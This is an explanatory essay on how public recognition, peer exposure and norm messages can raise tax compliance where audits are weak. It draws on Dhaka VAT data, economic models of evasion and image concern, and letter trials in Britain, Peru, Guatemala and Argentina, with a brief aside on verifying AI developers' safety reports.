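# Public recognition and peer comparison as compliance incentives where audits are weak

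## Rules that few people are ever checked on

Public recognition and peer comparison are ways of getting people or firms to follow a rule by changing what others know about them or what they know about others. An authority might publish everyone's record, give certificates to those who comply, or tell each party how many of its neighbours comply. These measures appeal most to authorities whose audits are weak. An audit is an outside party's check of whether what someone reported or did is true and sufficient. Economists have studied public recognition and peer comparison mainly in taxation.

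Small businesses in Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, are subject to value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales from which each seller deducts the VAT it has already paid to its suppliers. The *Added Value Tax Act, 1991* set the rate at 15 per cent, but firms with a small turnover can choose a "package" instead, a flat 9,000 taka a year with no receipts to submit. *Increasing Tax Compliance through Social Recognition* (Chetty, Mobarak and Singhal, 2014) reports that 9.3 per cent of firms in its study area in the south of the city paid VAT in 2012. *The Social Network of Firms* (Ahmed, Chetty and colleagues, 2012) gives an earlier count from the same project, in which 8.2 per cent of permanent firms paid any tax, although the law required all of them to pay something.

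### The arithmetic of evasion

The standard economic account of why people do or don't pay tax goes back to a 1972 paper by Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo, which treats a false return as a gamble. *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later survey of the theory, sets out the model. A taxpayer has a true income W, which the tax office does not know, and faces a tax rate t. He leaves an amount e out of his return. If the office does not find out, he is te better off than if he had been honest. With probability p it does find out, and he pays a penalty rate θ on the hidden amount. This rate includes the tax itself and is higher than t, so he ends up (θ − t)e worse off than if he had been honest. He chooses e to maximise his expected utility, (1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Z), where Y is his income if he escapes detection and Z is his income if he is caught.

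Hiding the first taka is worth his while when

t > pθ

or, in words, when the tax saved exceeds the chance of detection times what he then owes. Risk aversion drops out of this condition, because a taxpayer who has hidden almost nothing has almost the same income whether the office catches him or not. It matters again when he decides how much to hide. A higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty reduces evasion in the model. A higher tax rate has no clear effect, since it makes hiding income more profitable but also leaves the taxpayer poorer and so less willing to gamble.

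Suppose that a shop owes the 9,000-taka package and that the tax office catches 2 per cent of shops that don't pay, a rate invented for illustration. A shop it catches would owe the tax plus a penalty of twice the tax, or 27,000 taka in all. The expected cost of not paying would then be 540 taka, compared with 9,000 for paying. For a shop that cares only about the average outcome, the two costs would be equal if the office caught one in three shops that don't pay. At a 2 per cent detection rate, the office would have to demand 450,000 taka from each shop it caught, fifty times the tax, to make them equal.

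The law as written was somewhat harsher on small sums than this. The original text of the *Added Value Tax Act, 1991* set a fine of 50,000 taka for failing to register or to file, and a fine for a false return of up to 50,000 taka or twice the tax, whichever was higher. Adding 50,000 taka to the 9,000 due lowers the break-even rate to about 15 per cent. A shopkeeper who dislikes risk would start paying at a lower rate, but 2 per cent is far below 15 per cent.

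Critics of the model have complained that it predicts far too much cheating. Sandmo takes the case of a θ equal to twice t, where anyone who expects to be caught less than half the time should cheat, and notes that realistic audit rates are well below one in ten. He has two replies. People may believe that detection is likelier than it is, and what they believe is what counts. And in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax office, which makes p practically equal to one for an employee whatever the audit rate. A shopkeeper selling for cash has no employer to report him, and in Dhaka the model's bleak prediction is not far from what the researchers counted. (Non-payment may have duller causes too. Only 38 per cent of the firms surveyed there agreed that most firms know what is exempt from the tax.)

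Allingham and Sandmo allowed for reputation in one version of their 1972 model, where discovery brings a social stigma that lowers the value to the taxpayer of his remaining income. Later extensions often left reputation costs out to focus on tax rates, penalties and risk aversion, according to *The Shadow Price of Morality*. Because the stigma in the 1972 model comes only with discovery, a low detection rate reduces the expected stigma as well as the expected fine. With a published list of who has paid, however, a non-payer's neighbours find out even without an audit.

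### Why checking is weak

Audits take skilled staff and time. In *Improving Tax Compliance in Developing Economies*, Ahmed, Chetty and colleagues (2012) point out that most research on audits has studied the threat of an audit, and that a threat may work for a while but eventually needs real audits behind it. Bangladesh's tax authority, the National Board of Revenue, picked about 88,000 income tax returns from the 2023–24 tax year for audit, according to the Bengali-language newspaper Prothom Alo, and about 4.25 million people had filed in the year of the article. The two figures belong to different years, but they suggest an audit rate of around 2 per cent. More than 12 million people hold a taxpayer number, but the Board selected only from submitted returns, so people who never file could not be picked.

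An auditor who turns up may find little to examine. The 1991 Act requires registered firms to keep invoices, stock records and accounts for at least six years, but many have no full record of their sales. This matters most in deciding whether a firm should pay the package or regular VAT, which depends on its turnover. Firms in the Dhaka survey estimated that only about 10 per cent of businesses around them were small enough for the package. The area's tax commissioner agreed, and thought only the smallest, most makeshift firms could survive on so little turnover. But to charge a firm regular VAT, the tax office must prove its turnover, which Ahmed and colleagues call "almost impossible" where customers pay cash and there is nothing to check the firm's figures against. The authority had introduced the package for this reason, to collect at least something from firms it knew owed more.

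The tax office's own files were not much better. The researchers had to type in payment data from ledger books and loose forms, then match firms by hand and by algorithm across databases where "Jeweler's Heaven" might appear as "Jowler's Haven". The authority has since moved much of this online. But a system to compare people's declared income with their bank deposits, cars and land is still only planned, and the data warehouse it needs is two to three years away, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *NBR plans data-driven system to track taxpayers’ income, spending, assets*.

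Auditors also need a reason to work hard and stay honest. In many public services, the authority can ask the public to report lazy or corrupt officials. This works poorly for tax because a taxpayer who is cheating gains from a lazy auditor and has no wish to complain. He may even prefer a corrupt one, provided that the two of them share the savings and the auditor does not simply extort money from him. J-PAL's *Social Incentives and Tax Compliance in Bangladesh*, a summary of the Dhaka research by a network that promotes randomised trials, gives such collusion as a main reason why punishment-based collection can fail.

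Finally, a tax authority that finds unpaid tax may still fail to collect it. The 1972 model assumes that discovery amounts to conviction, which Sandmo acknowledges is a simplification. In Bangladesh, 445 billion taka of VAT was held up in 11,575 court cases, according to a document from the tax authority's VAT wing described in The Financial Express' *Plethora of products, services under tax surveillance*. That equals about 45 days of the authority's revenue from all taxes. Some of those claims may be wrong, and firms are entitled to dispute them, but even a correct demand is a weak threat if it can be held up in court for years.

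The authority has also had to bargain. Mala's *NBR targets Tk 80b VAT arrear recovery* reports that about 650 large businesses together owe nearly 100 billion taka of VAT, most of it the subject of High Court cases. Under a scheme that began in July 2026, a business that pays the full principal within six months owes interest for only the latest 24 months. This may well be the sensible way to recover the money, but in the model it also lowers θ retroactively, and a firm that expects another such offer will count on the lower θ from the start.

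### What an outsider can see

So far "complying" has meant several things. A firm subject to VAT must register, file returns, pay, and pay the right amount, and it can stop at any of these steps. Economists call each step a compliance margin. Some steps are much easier than others for anyone outside the firm to observe.

| Step | Share of firms taking it | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Registering | 34.1% of surveyed Dhaka firms | The tax office's register |
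| Filing monthly returns | 16% of registered firms, on the tax authority's figures | The returns the office receives |
| Paying something | 2.6% paid the package in the past year; 5.7% paid regular VAT in the past quarter | Payment records |
| Paying the right amount | Unknown | An audit |

The Dhaka shares in the table come from Ahmed and colleagues, who found many firms that had registered but then neither filed nor paid. Tax officials call these firms "stopfilers". Registering, filing and paying are easy to confuse. J-PAL, for example, gives the 9.3 per cent for 2012 as the share of firms that filed, but in the researchers' own policy brief it is the share that paid.

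Registration is the easiest step to observe and probably the easiest to increase. A special campaign produced 131,000 new VAT registrations in December 2025, according to a government notice that the Bangladeshi news site Jago News reported in January 2026. Other registered firms have stopped filing, so it is doubtful how many of the new ones will file returns, let alone pay what they owe.

Only an audit can establish whether a payment was correct, but in Dhaka many of the firms that paid the VAT package very likely paid too little. About a third of the firms that paid any VAT paid the package, while firms estimated that about a tenth of businesses were small enough to qualify. The mismatch is worse than it looks because the firms that pay tend to be bigger. One per cent of businesses with at most one employee paid regular VAT, compared with ten per cent of those with three or more. Any list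 of taxpayers would still show the firms that underpaid as having paid.

Ahmed and colleagues count it as an advantage that a recognition scheme can rest on what firms actually paid, which the office can verify cheaply, without establishing what they truly owed. I agree where the aim is to get firms to pay at all. They add that neighbours can supply some of the information the office lacks. When they asked firms to estimate the turnover of the businesses they dealt with most, the answers were close to what those businesses reported about themselves, so neighbours may know when a shop that pays only the package owes more. Neighbours cannot help with rules whose breach they cannot see. For those rules, a scheme can reward only the visible step, and it may end up rewarding false reports.

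### Five measures that need few audits

Peer comparison is any measure that compares one party's compliance with that of similar parties. In 2013, as part of a field experiment, the tax authority sent Dhaka firms letters that used three forms of it.

In a *norm message*, the authority tells the recipient how many others comply, without showing the recipient's own record to anyone. Some of the Dhaka letters gave the rates of registration, filing and payment among firms in the recipient's immediate area. In *peer exposure*, the authority shows a party's record to its peers, or announces that it will. Other Dhaka letters warned firms that a second letter would tell their neighbours whether they had complied.

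*Public recognition* is a visible honour for compliance, such as a certificate, a ceremony or a place on a list of the best. In Dhaka it was a gold, silver or bronze card. The researchers planned to award bronze for registering, silver for paying the package and gold for paying regular VAT above a set amount, so that a poor market and a smart shopping centre could each earn some level of card. *Shaming* means publishing the names of those who fail to comply. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it might deter litterers and drunk drivers. A *rating* is a published score or grade given to each party on a common scale, such as the hygiene grade that a city requires restaurants to display in the window.

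All of these measures need accurate records. Listing a firm as a defaulter when it has paid harms the firm, and other firms will soon stop trusting the list. The first Dhaka letter therefore included what the tax office had on file for each firm, so the firm could correct any errors. This also showed that the office could match tax records to particular shops. Ratings require more than the other four measures because somebody has to judge how well each party has done, not just whether it took a step. A grade based only on a party's own account is no more reliable than that account.

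Safety reporting by frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, is similarly hard to check. These companies publish or file documents about their models' risks, tests, safeguards and incidents, and about their own safety rules. Some of these documents are covered by pledges or reporting laws. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model and which risks it covers. But an outsider would need access to the model, the test records and the staff to find out whether the company ran the tests as described or left out results it disliked, and few outsiders have that access.

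## How the wish to be well thought of affects compliance

A shopkeeper who expects no audit has little to fear from the tax office, but he may still care what his neighbours and customers think of him. Economists often describe this concern with a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. They used it in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) to explain why people vote, give blood or donate to charity at their own expense, and why paying them for it sometimes backfires. Their *Laws and Norms* (2025, first circulated as a working paper in 2011) applies a simpler version of the model to taxes, fines and laws.

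### What others conclude from compliance

In the simpler version, a person either follows a rule or breaks it. If there is no reward or fine, he complies when

v − c + μ[E(v | complies) − E(v | does not)] ≥ 0

- v is his willingness to comply for its own sake, for example because he thinks everyone ought to pay tax. He knows his own v, but other people know only how willingness varies across the population.
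- c is what complying costs him, including the tax itself and the time it takes to file.
- E(v | complies) is the average willingness of the people who comply. Onlookers cannot see anyone's v, so they assume this average about anybody who complies. E(v | does not) is the average among everybody else.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the weight of other people's opinion. It is higher when more people see what he did or remember it for longer, and when he cares more about their opinion or has more to gain from it.

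The difference in the square brackets, or the esteem gap, is how much better people think of someone who complies than of someone who doesn't. Multiplying it by μ gives the image payoff from complying.

A more willing person always has more reason to comply, so there is a cutoff, x, above which everyone complies and below which nobody does. Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and complying costs 0.8. If nobody can see who complies, μ is zero and only people with a v above 0.8 comply, which is 20 per cent of the population. Now suppose the authority publishes a list of who has complied, which raises μ to 0.4. The average willingness is (1 + x)/2 among people above the cutoff and x/2 among people below it, so the esteem gap is 1/2 wherever the cutoff lies. The image payoff is therefore 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.2. The cutoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and compliance doubles to 40 per cent, although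 nobody's v has changed.

Making an act less visible can cancel the effect of making it easier. Postal voting in Switzerland made it easier to vote, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Patricia Funk, whose study Bénabou and Tirole describe, found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes. In their model, the cost of voting (c) and its visibility (μ) had both fallen.

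### Honour and stigma

With an even spread, the esteem gap stays the same however many people comply, but usually it changes. When compliance rises, the new compliers are less willing than the earlier ones, so the average willingness among compliers falls and complying earns less honour. Average willingness also falls among the remaining non-compliers, so the stigma of not complying grows. The gap widens if the average falls faster among non-compliers and narrows if it falls faster among compliers.

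Take a population in which unwilling people are rare. If the density of v is 2v, the number of people at each level of willingness rises in proportion to v. Compliers then have an average willingness of 2(1 + x + x²)/(3(1 + x)), and non-compliers have an average of 2x/3. Subtracting one from the other gives an esteem gap of

2 / (3(1 + x))

which grows as x falls, that is, as more people comply. Stigma does most of the work here, since a non-payer shows himself to be one of a small and unusually selfish minority. If the density is 2(1 − v) instead, willing people are rare, and the gap becomes

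2 / (3(2 − x))

which grows as x rises and fewer people comply. Honour does most of the work in this population, where someone who pays stands out.

| Share who comply | Gap when unwilling people are rare | Gap with an even spread | Gap when willing people are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

If unwilling people are rare, peer exposure should put the most pressure on people when nearly everyone already complies. If willing people are rare instead, the pressure should be greatest when hardly anyone complies.

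Bénabou and Tirole think the most natural assumption is a single-peaked distribution, with most people in the middle and few at either end. The esteem gap is then smallest at a middling rate of compliance, where complying and not complying are both common and neither reveals much about a person. It is larger for acts that only the best people do, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, and for acts that all but the worst people do, such as not mistreating one's family. With a U-shaped distribution, where people are mostly either very willing or very unwilling, the gap is largest in the middle. An authority that knows only its compliance rate therefore can't tell how strong the pressure will be. The Dhaka letters went to areas with different rates of compliance, so they offer a test of the predictions.

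Such a test needs care, because the number of people who give in depends on how many are close to the cutoff as well as on the pressure on each person. Bénabou and Tirole make this point about material incentives. Suppose again that exposure raises μ from 0 to 0.4, in the population where unwilling people are rare. If complying costs 0.9, compliance rises from 19 to 44 per cent. If it costs 0.4, compliance rises from 84 to 97 per cent. The second rise is only about half as large in percentage points, but about 80 per cent of the people who were not complying now do so, compared with about 30 per cent in the first case. Researchers could report either case as the one where exposure "works better", depending on which measure they use.

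The stigma of not complying can also grow as more people comply, which in turn persuades others to comply. Bénabou and Tirole call this the social multiplier. If it is strong enough, the same town could settle at either a high or a low rate of compliance.

The multiplier also works in reverse. In 1990 the British government replaced the local property tax with a poll tax, a flat charge on each adult, which was so unpopular that it lasted only until 1993. *Laws and Norms* describes a study by Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson of payment to local councils from 1980 to 2009. Evasion jumped from about 3 per cent before the poll tax to about 15 per cent, then fell slowly, and was still above its old level in 2009, long after the property-based tax had returned. Councils with a bigger initial revolt stayed less compliant than the others, even after the researchers controlled for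 many economic and political factors. This would fit with evasion having lost some of its stigma, but residents may also have learned that not paying had few consequences, and that lesson would fade slowly too.

### When a reward spoils the signal

Authorities often add a prize, a discount or a fine to publicity. Outside incentives like these can weaken a person's own motive to comply, an effect called crowding out. Bénabou and Tirole's version is narrower than the everyday idea that money corrupts people. In their model, v stays the same and the image payoff shrinks.

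In the simpler model, where everyone values money equally, a reward cannot reduce compliance, but it can have less effect than expected. If few people comply and others admire them, a reward brings in people who are less willing, which reduces the honour of complying and cancels part of the reward's effect. If nearly everyone complies, a small fine can have more effect than expected, because each extra complier adds to the stigma of not complying. Bénabou and Tirole treat paying taxes as an example of the second case. That seems right for British councils with 97 per cent compliance, but doubtful for an area of Dhaka where fewer than one firm in ten paid VAT.

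For a reward to backfire altogether, people must also differ in how much they care about money. This is the case that Bénabou and Tirole worked out in 2006. When someone does a good deed for a reward, onlookers cannot tell whether he is public-spirited or just likes money, so they learn less about his willingness. (Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.) Suppose that people choose how much to contribute, that y is the reward for each unit, and that willingness and the taste for money are unrelated and normally distributed. Onlookers then give a person's contribution the weight

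ρ(y) = 1 / (1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²)

as evidence of his willingness, where σ_a² is the variance of willingness in the population and σ_y² is the variance of the taste for money. With no reward, the weight is 1. If the two variances are equal, a reward of 1 cuts the weight to 1/2 and a reward of 2 cuts it to 1/5.

In a simple case of this model, the average contribution is the average willingness plus y + μρ(y), where y is the reward and μρ(y) is the amount that concern for image adds. If μ is 4, image adds 4 when there is no reward. A reward of 2 adds 2 itself but reduces the image term to 0.8, for a total of 2.8, so people contribute less than they would with no reward. Any reward between about 0.3 and 3.7 lowers contributions in this way. A larger reward raises them, but the authority then pays a lot, including for contributions it was already getting free.

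Bénabou and Tirole use as an illustration a blood donation experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, which shows a similar pattern only among women. Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people whether they would join a donor programme. Among the women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent when offered about 7 dollars, and 53 per cent when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity. Among the men, the shares were 28, 37 and 33 per cent respectively. Bénabou and Tirole explain the difference by suggesting that appearing caring matters more to women, which would give them a higher μ. The model predicts both the women's higher starting rate and its fall when they were offered payment, but nobody measured μ, and each of the six groups had only about forty people.

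A fine can spoil the signal in the same way. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when day-care centres fined parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Once lateness had a price, punctuality may have been weaker evidence of a parent's consideration for the staff. Some parents may instead have decided that the fine entitled them to the extra time, which would be a change in v or c rather than in image.

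People differ in how much they crave admiration, so the more public an honour is, the more onlookers suspect that those who earn it wanted to be seen. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that this suspicion limits what praise and shame can achieve, so doubling the publicity need not double the effect. Letting winners refuse the prize may not help, since a public refusal can also look like a bid for admiration.

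### Two other reasons why a letter might work

Suppose a tax office warns shops that it will show their payment records to their neighbours, and more shops then pay. The owners may have wanted to protect their image, but the warning could also have worked in two other ways.

An owner may learn that more of his neighbours pay than he had thought. He might then pay because he thinks it fair to do his share, or because he takes what others do as a guide to what is sensible. This explanation overlaps with concern for his image. If nearly everyone pays, he will stand out if he doesn't, and he may realise this even from a private message about how many others pay. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, learning that people are generally more willing to comply than he had thought has the same effect on compliance as a reward of equivalent size.

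Publishing the compliance rate can also discourage firms from paying, especially where only a tenth of them do. An authority that wants more compliance therefore has a reason to announce high rates and withhold low ones. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a well-meaning authority would do this, and that people who understand its motives will infer from its silence that compliance is low. People may also take a harsh new penalty as a sign that evasion is widespread.

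The letter may instead have made the owner think he was being watched by the tax office, which has his name and address and evidently knows what he has paid. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, this raises p, his perceived chance of detection. He may then pay even if he doesn't care what his neighbours think. However, the change in his belief would have to be large, because the break-even detection rate for the VAT package is about 15 per cent.

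Shop owners may comply because they want to be well thought of, because they fear an audit, or because they learn from one another's behaviour. If they care about their image, they benefit only from the steps others can see, so a threat to tell neighbours whether a shop has paid should bring in more payments without making the amounts more accurate. If they fear an audit, both the number of payments and their accuracy should improve, whoever else sees the record. If they are learning from one another, the effect should depend on the compliance rate they learn about, and a low rate might reduce payments.

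Researchers can better separate concern for reputation from fear of an audit by sending letters that differ in only one respect. If every shop owner gets a letter showing his own tax record, they can all see that the tax office has a file on them. If only some letters add that the neighbours will see the record too, any difference in payments between the two groups comes from that addition. The comparison isn't perfect, because owners may think an office that goes to the trouble of telling neighbours is also more likely to audit.

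Even an effect found without any audience could come from concern for image. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same equations to self-image because, they argue, people remember what they did better than why, and so judge their own character by their past conduct. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute. For an authority deciding whether to publish records, the useful test is the narrower one of whether people comply more when others can see them.

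### The price of pride and shame

The values of μ used so far are invented. A researcher can measure an image payoff in dollars by finding out what people would pay to have a result announced or kept quiet. Someone who would pay 3 dollars to have a good month at the gym announced and 3 dollars to hide a bad one has an image payoff of 3 dollars from the good month and minus 3 dollars from the bad month.

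Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, developed a way to measure image payoffs in money and used it in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Public recognition encouraged the desirable behaviour in every experiment, but it significantly increased the welfare of high performers and significantly reduced that of low performers. The researchers then fitted models of social signalling to the results to estimate whether recognition is an efficient policy.

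In Bénabou and Tirole's basic model, pride and shame cancel out across the population. In the example where willingness to comply is spread evenly and 40 per cent comply, onlookers credit compliers with a willingness of 0.8 and non-compliers with 0.3, while the population average is 0.5. So 40 per cent of people gain 0.3 each in esteem and 60 per cent lose 0.2 each, which adds up to zero. This assumes that image payoffs are linear, meaning that each further rise in esteem is worth as much as the last.

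Bénabou and Tirole note that a field experiment by Butera and colleagues found concave image payoffs, meaning that a fall in esteem hurts more than an equal rise pleases. Shame therefore outweighs pride across the whole group. Publicity may cost an authority very little, but it harms the people it exposes, and that harm does not appear in the authority's budget. The extra compliance can still be worth the harm, but an authority that counts only its own spending will use too much publicity. People who lose a lot from an honest record also have a motive to falsify it.

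Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of one part of the research, a real-effort experiment with classroom, laboratory and online participants, and reproduced the original results. That makes a calculation error less likely, but because he used the same data, it provides little evidence on whether other people would respond in the same way. Exercising and giving to charity also differ from paying tax because neither is legally required. People could feel more shame over an unpaid tax than over a missed gym session, or less where hardly anyone pays.

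### Whether the model fits firms

A model of individual behaviour fits a small shop quite well, because the person who decides whether to pay is also the one whose neighbours may think less of him. A company with thousands of staff and shareholders doesn't feel pride or shame, although its managers may, but the model doesn't require these feelings. Bénabou and Tirole allow for people who want a good reputation only because it is useful, as when employers prefer to hire someone who seems hard-working. A firm with a good reputation may similarly find it easier to attract customers, staff and investors.

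If every firm cares only about profit, v is the same for all of them, and onlookers learn nothing about it from which firms comply. Compliance can still be informative if it is cheaper for some firms than for others. A well-run restaurant can pass a hygiene inspection with little extra work, while a badly run one would have to retrain its staff and replace its equipment. Customers who see the certificate then learn something about how well the restaurant is run, and μ here is the extra profit the restaurant earns from their better opinion. If the certificate costs 80,000 taka and attracts customers who bring in 50,000 taka of extra profit, a firm with no other motive won't get one.

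It is less clear that customers would reward tax compliance. They may prefer a shop that leaves VAT off the bill, and investors may be pleased when a company finds ways to pay less. If so, exposure could make μ negative and discourage payment. The effect of exposure therefore depends largely on who sees the record and what they want from the firm.

A firm's compliance can also reveal its size, not just its honesty. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) mention that people may give to charity partly to show that they are rich. The gold card in Dhaka was for firms that paid regular VAT above a set amount, so it would also have marked out firms with large sales. A supplier deciding whether to give a shop credit might value the card for that reason alone. If more firms paid to earn the card, that would not prove that honesty had become more respectable.

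Crowding out may be weaker for firms, at least where the audience cares only about the result. A diner who wants a clean kitchen has no reason to mind that the restaurant cleaned it to win a prize. Motive matters more when customers use a firm's visible conduct to judge conduct they can't see. If a firm gets a large tax discount for publishing a safety policy, the policy is poor evidence that the firm takes care in other ways. Bénabou and Tirole similarly suggest that agencies rating companies on social responsibility should give less credit for good deeds that bring publicity.

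The model also assumes a very large population, in which no individual's choice affects the averages onlookers use. But in an industry with five firms, one firm's decision can change what people expect of the other four. Customers and investors may also know each firm's history so well that one more act of compliance hardly changes their opinion. A firm with no track record would then have the most to gain from complying in public.

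## Telling people how many others comply

A message about how many others comply gives the recipient no new audience to impress, so it can work only by changing what he believes about other people or the authority. According to *When You Know Your Neighbour Pays Taxes* (Alm, Bloomquist and McKee, 2016), people are more likely to file and report their taxes when they believe others do, and may start cheating when they believe others cheat. Economists call this conditional cooperation. It may come from a sense of fairness, since someone who pays while his neighbours don't is also paying for the street lights they use.

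### What a compliance rate can change

Del Carpio (2013), in *Are the Neighbors Cheating?*, adds conditional cooperation to Allingham and Sandmo's gamble. In her model, a resident who owes a fixed tax pays it if

p̂(1 + s) + β₀ + β₁λ̂ ≥ 1

where every term is a share of the tax bill.

- p̂ is the resident's own estimate of the chance that the municipality will take legal action, and s is the penalty on top of the tax.
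- β₀ is how much not paying would trouble him even if nobody else paid.
- λ̂ is the share of residents he thinks pay, and β₁ is how much more not paying troubles him as that share rises.

Before running an experiment in two districts of Lima, Peru, Del Carpio asked roughly 130 residents in each what share of their neighbours paid property tax. In Barranco, the average guess was 44 per cent and the true figure was 66. Suppose β₁ is 0.5, an invented value. Learning the true figure would then add 0.5 × 0.22, or 0.11, to the left side for the average resident, which is worth as much to him as an 11 per cent discount for paying. But a resident who had guessed 80 per cent would lower his estimate, which would subtract 0.07. Guesses in Barranco varied widely, so the same truthful letter could make one resident more likely to pay and his neighbour less likely.

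Telling people the compliance rate can also change p̂. If the municipality can afford to take only a limited number of non-payers to court, each one faces a greater risk when there are fewer of them. A resident who learns that most people pay may therefore become more afraid of court action, even though the letter contains no threat.

### Nine out of ten people in Britain

Hallsworth, List and colleagues (2017) ran the two best-known trials with the British tax authority and reported them in *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector*. The first covered 101,471 people who had declared their income but had not paid the tax on it by the deadline of 31 July 2011. Some got the standard reminder of about a hundred words, and the others got the same text with one or two sentences added.

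The simplest added sentence, "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time," raised the share of people who had paid within 23 days by 1.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 36 per cent. Adding "in the UK" after "people" brought the effect to 2.1 points, which was not significantly larger. A third version, which also told recipients they were among a "very small minority" who still owed the money, had an effect of 3.8 points.

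Hallsworth and colleagues usually quote 5.1 points for that third letter, an estimate that controls for age, gender and size of debt. Such controls should make little difference in a randomised trial, and they hardly changed the estimates for the other letters, so the estimate without them, 3.8 points, seems safer. The researchers also use 3.8 to calculate how much revenue the letter brought forward (£1.8 million).

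The third letter brought payments forward. By day 70, after further reminders and phone calls, about 80 per cent of the debtors had paid, and the third letter's lead had shrunk to 1 percentage point. Most of the letters' effect came from the standard reminder. Every debtor was sent a letter, so the researchers could estimate the effect of the reminder itself only because the letters went out over several days. Among people whose letters had arrived, 9.6 per cent paid within the first eight days, compared with 2.5 per cent of those still waiting for theirs.

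A second trial, with 119,527 debtors in 2012, helps to show which part of the message mattered.

| Sentence added to the reminder | Rise in share paying within 23 days |
|---|---|
| The great majority of people in the UK pay on time | 1.4 points |
| The great majority in your local area pay on time | 2.2 points |
| Most people with a debt like yours have paid by now | 3.0 points |
| Both of the previous two | 5.0 points |
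| Nine out of ten pay on time, and you are in the very small minority | 4.2 points |
| You are in the very small minority (no rate given) | 4.7 points |
| We are charging you interest on this amount | 3.9 points |

Telling people that they were in a small minority worked about as well without the compliance rate as with it, so the rate may have mattered less than singling out the reader. Recipients may also have felt threatened. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, participants found the letters that produced the 4.2, 4.7 and 5.0 point effects more threatening than a plain norm message, although they did not think detection was more likely. The notice about interest, which contained no norm, did nearly as well as the best of these letters.

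Small changes in wording also affected payment. Some letters in the second trial gave the results of a survey on whether everyone should pay tax on time. The version with "88% of people agree" raised payment by 3.4 points, and the version with "Nine out of ten people agree" raised it by 1.7. Because such similar messages can have such different effects, one message's failure is poor evidence against norm messages in general.

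### What the norm adds to a letter

Del Carpio's experiment in Lima included the comparison group that the British trials lacked. Ten days before a payment deadline in May 2013, the municipalities sent some residents a letter with the date, a statement that the large majority of residents "comply voluntarily", and a bar chart of the previous year's payers and non-payers. Other residents got only a reminder of the date, and a large group got nothing. Excluding residents who had already paid, 29 per cent of those who got no letter had paid about a month after the deadline. The letter about other residents' compliance raised this share by 5.1 percentage points and the plain reminder raised it by 3.0, a difference that is not statistically significant.

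The early response came mostly from residents who always paid. The norm letter raised payment among them by about 19 points and the plain reminder by about 15, so many had probably just needed to know the due date. Del Carpio checked payment again in one district, Jesús María, after the municipality had begun sending its usual warnings. By then the norm letter's lead over the reminder had grown to 3.8 points, which was still not significant. Much of that lead came from residents who sometimes paid and sometimes didn't. The result is only suggestive, but the norm may explain it, because these residents had all been warned by then and could hardly have forgotten that they owed money.

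She also checked whether the letters had changed what people believed, which few of these trials have done. In a survey of 2,376 residents of Jesús María, those who got no letter guessed on average that 66 per cent of the district paid. The norm letter raised that guess by 3.7 points, and a plain reminder with no information about other people raised it by 3.3. Del Carpio suggests that residents thought many people forget to pay and assumed that others had been reminded too. The norm letter also raised residents' estimates of how many non-payers the municipality discovers, by 3.4 points. It is therefore hard to attribute the rise in payment after the norm letter to residents thinking that more of their neighbours pay. Del Carpio attributes part of the effect to a stronger wish to comply for its own sake, but this relies on a model in which believing that enforcement is stricter makes people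 pay less, a result she finds puzzling.

The strongest evidence that telling people how many others comply can make a letter more effective comes from Guatemala. *Behavioral Interventions in Tax Compliance* (Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial with 43,387 individuals and firms that had not declared their income tax for 2013. Some got no letter, some got the tax authority's usual letter, and the rest got one of four versions of a simpler letter. One of the four stated that 64.5 per cent of taxpayers had already paid. Over the following 11 weeks, taxpayers sent this version paid an average of 13.97 dollars more than those sent no letter, who paid less than 7 dollars on average. They also paid 6.69 dollars more than those sent an otherwise identical letter without that statement, a statistically significant difference.

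All the letters made people more likely to file a declaration, but only two made them more likely to pay, so filing rates alone would not show whether a letter raised payment. Those two were the norm letter and a letter that presented failure to declare as a deliberate choice rather than an oversight. The deliberate-choice letter, which did not mention a norm, raised payments by 17.95 dollars. This was more than the norm letter did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

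The gains in Guatemala, unlike those in Britain, lasted at least 12 months, and people who had received either of the two best letters were more likely to pay the same tax the next year without another reminder. Kettle and colleagues argue that letters can raise new money where many people would otherwise never pay, whereas in richer countries nearly everyone pays eventually and a letter mainly gets them to pay sooner. The Guatemalan result is therefore more relevant than the British one to an authority with weak audits, even though it comes from a single trial.

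### Three out of ten people in Junín

Castro and Scartascini (2013), in *Tax Compliance and Enforcement in the Pampas*, found that people told how many others paid a local tax were, on average, no more likely to pay it than people whose bills had no message. Their trial covered about 23,000 people in Junín, Argentina, who owed a tax based mostly on the width of their property and the services it received. In August 2011, the municipality printed a message on some of its bills, illustrated with seven large figures and three small ones. It asked recipients whether they knew that only three out of ten taxpayers did not pay, and added, "What about you?"

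Another group's bills showed that a debt of 1,000 pesos would grow by 269 pesos in a year and warned of legal action, with a picture of a gavel. This raised the share who paid by 4 to 5 percentage points. A third message, about the street lights and sewers the municipality had installed, had no average effect either.

The result does not rule out a small effect, because only about 2,500 people got each message. If around 40 per cent of people pay in a normal billing period, a rough calculation gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so the trial could easily have missed an effect like the 1.3 points from the plainest British sentence. It should have detected an effect of 4 or 5 points.

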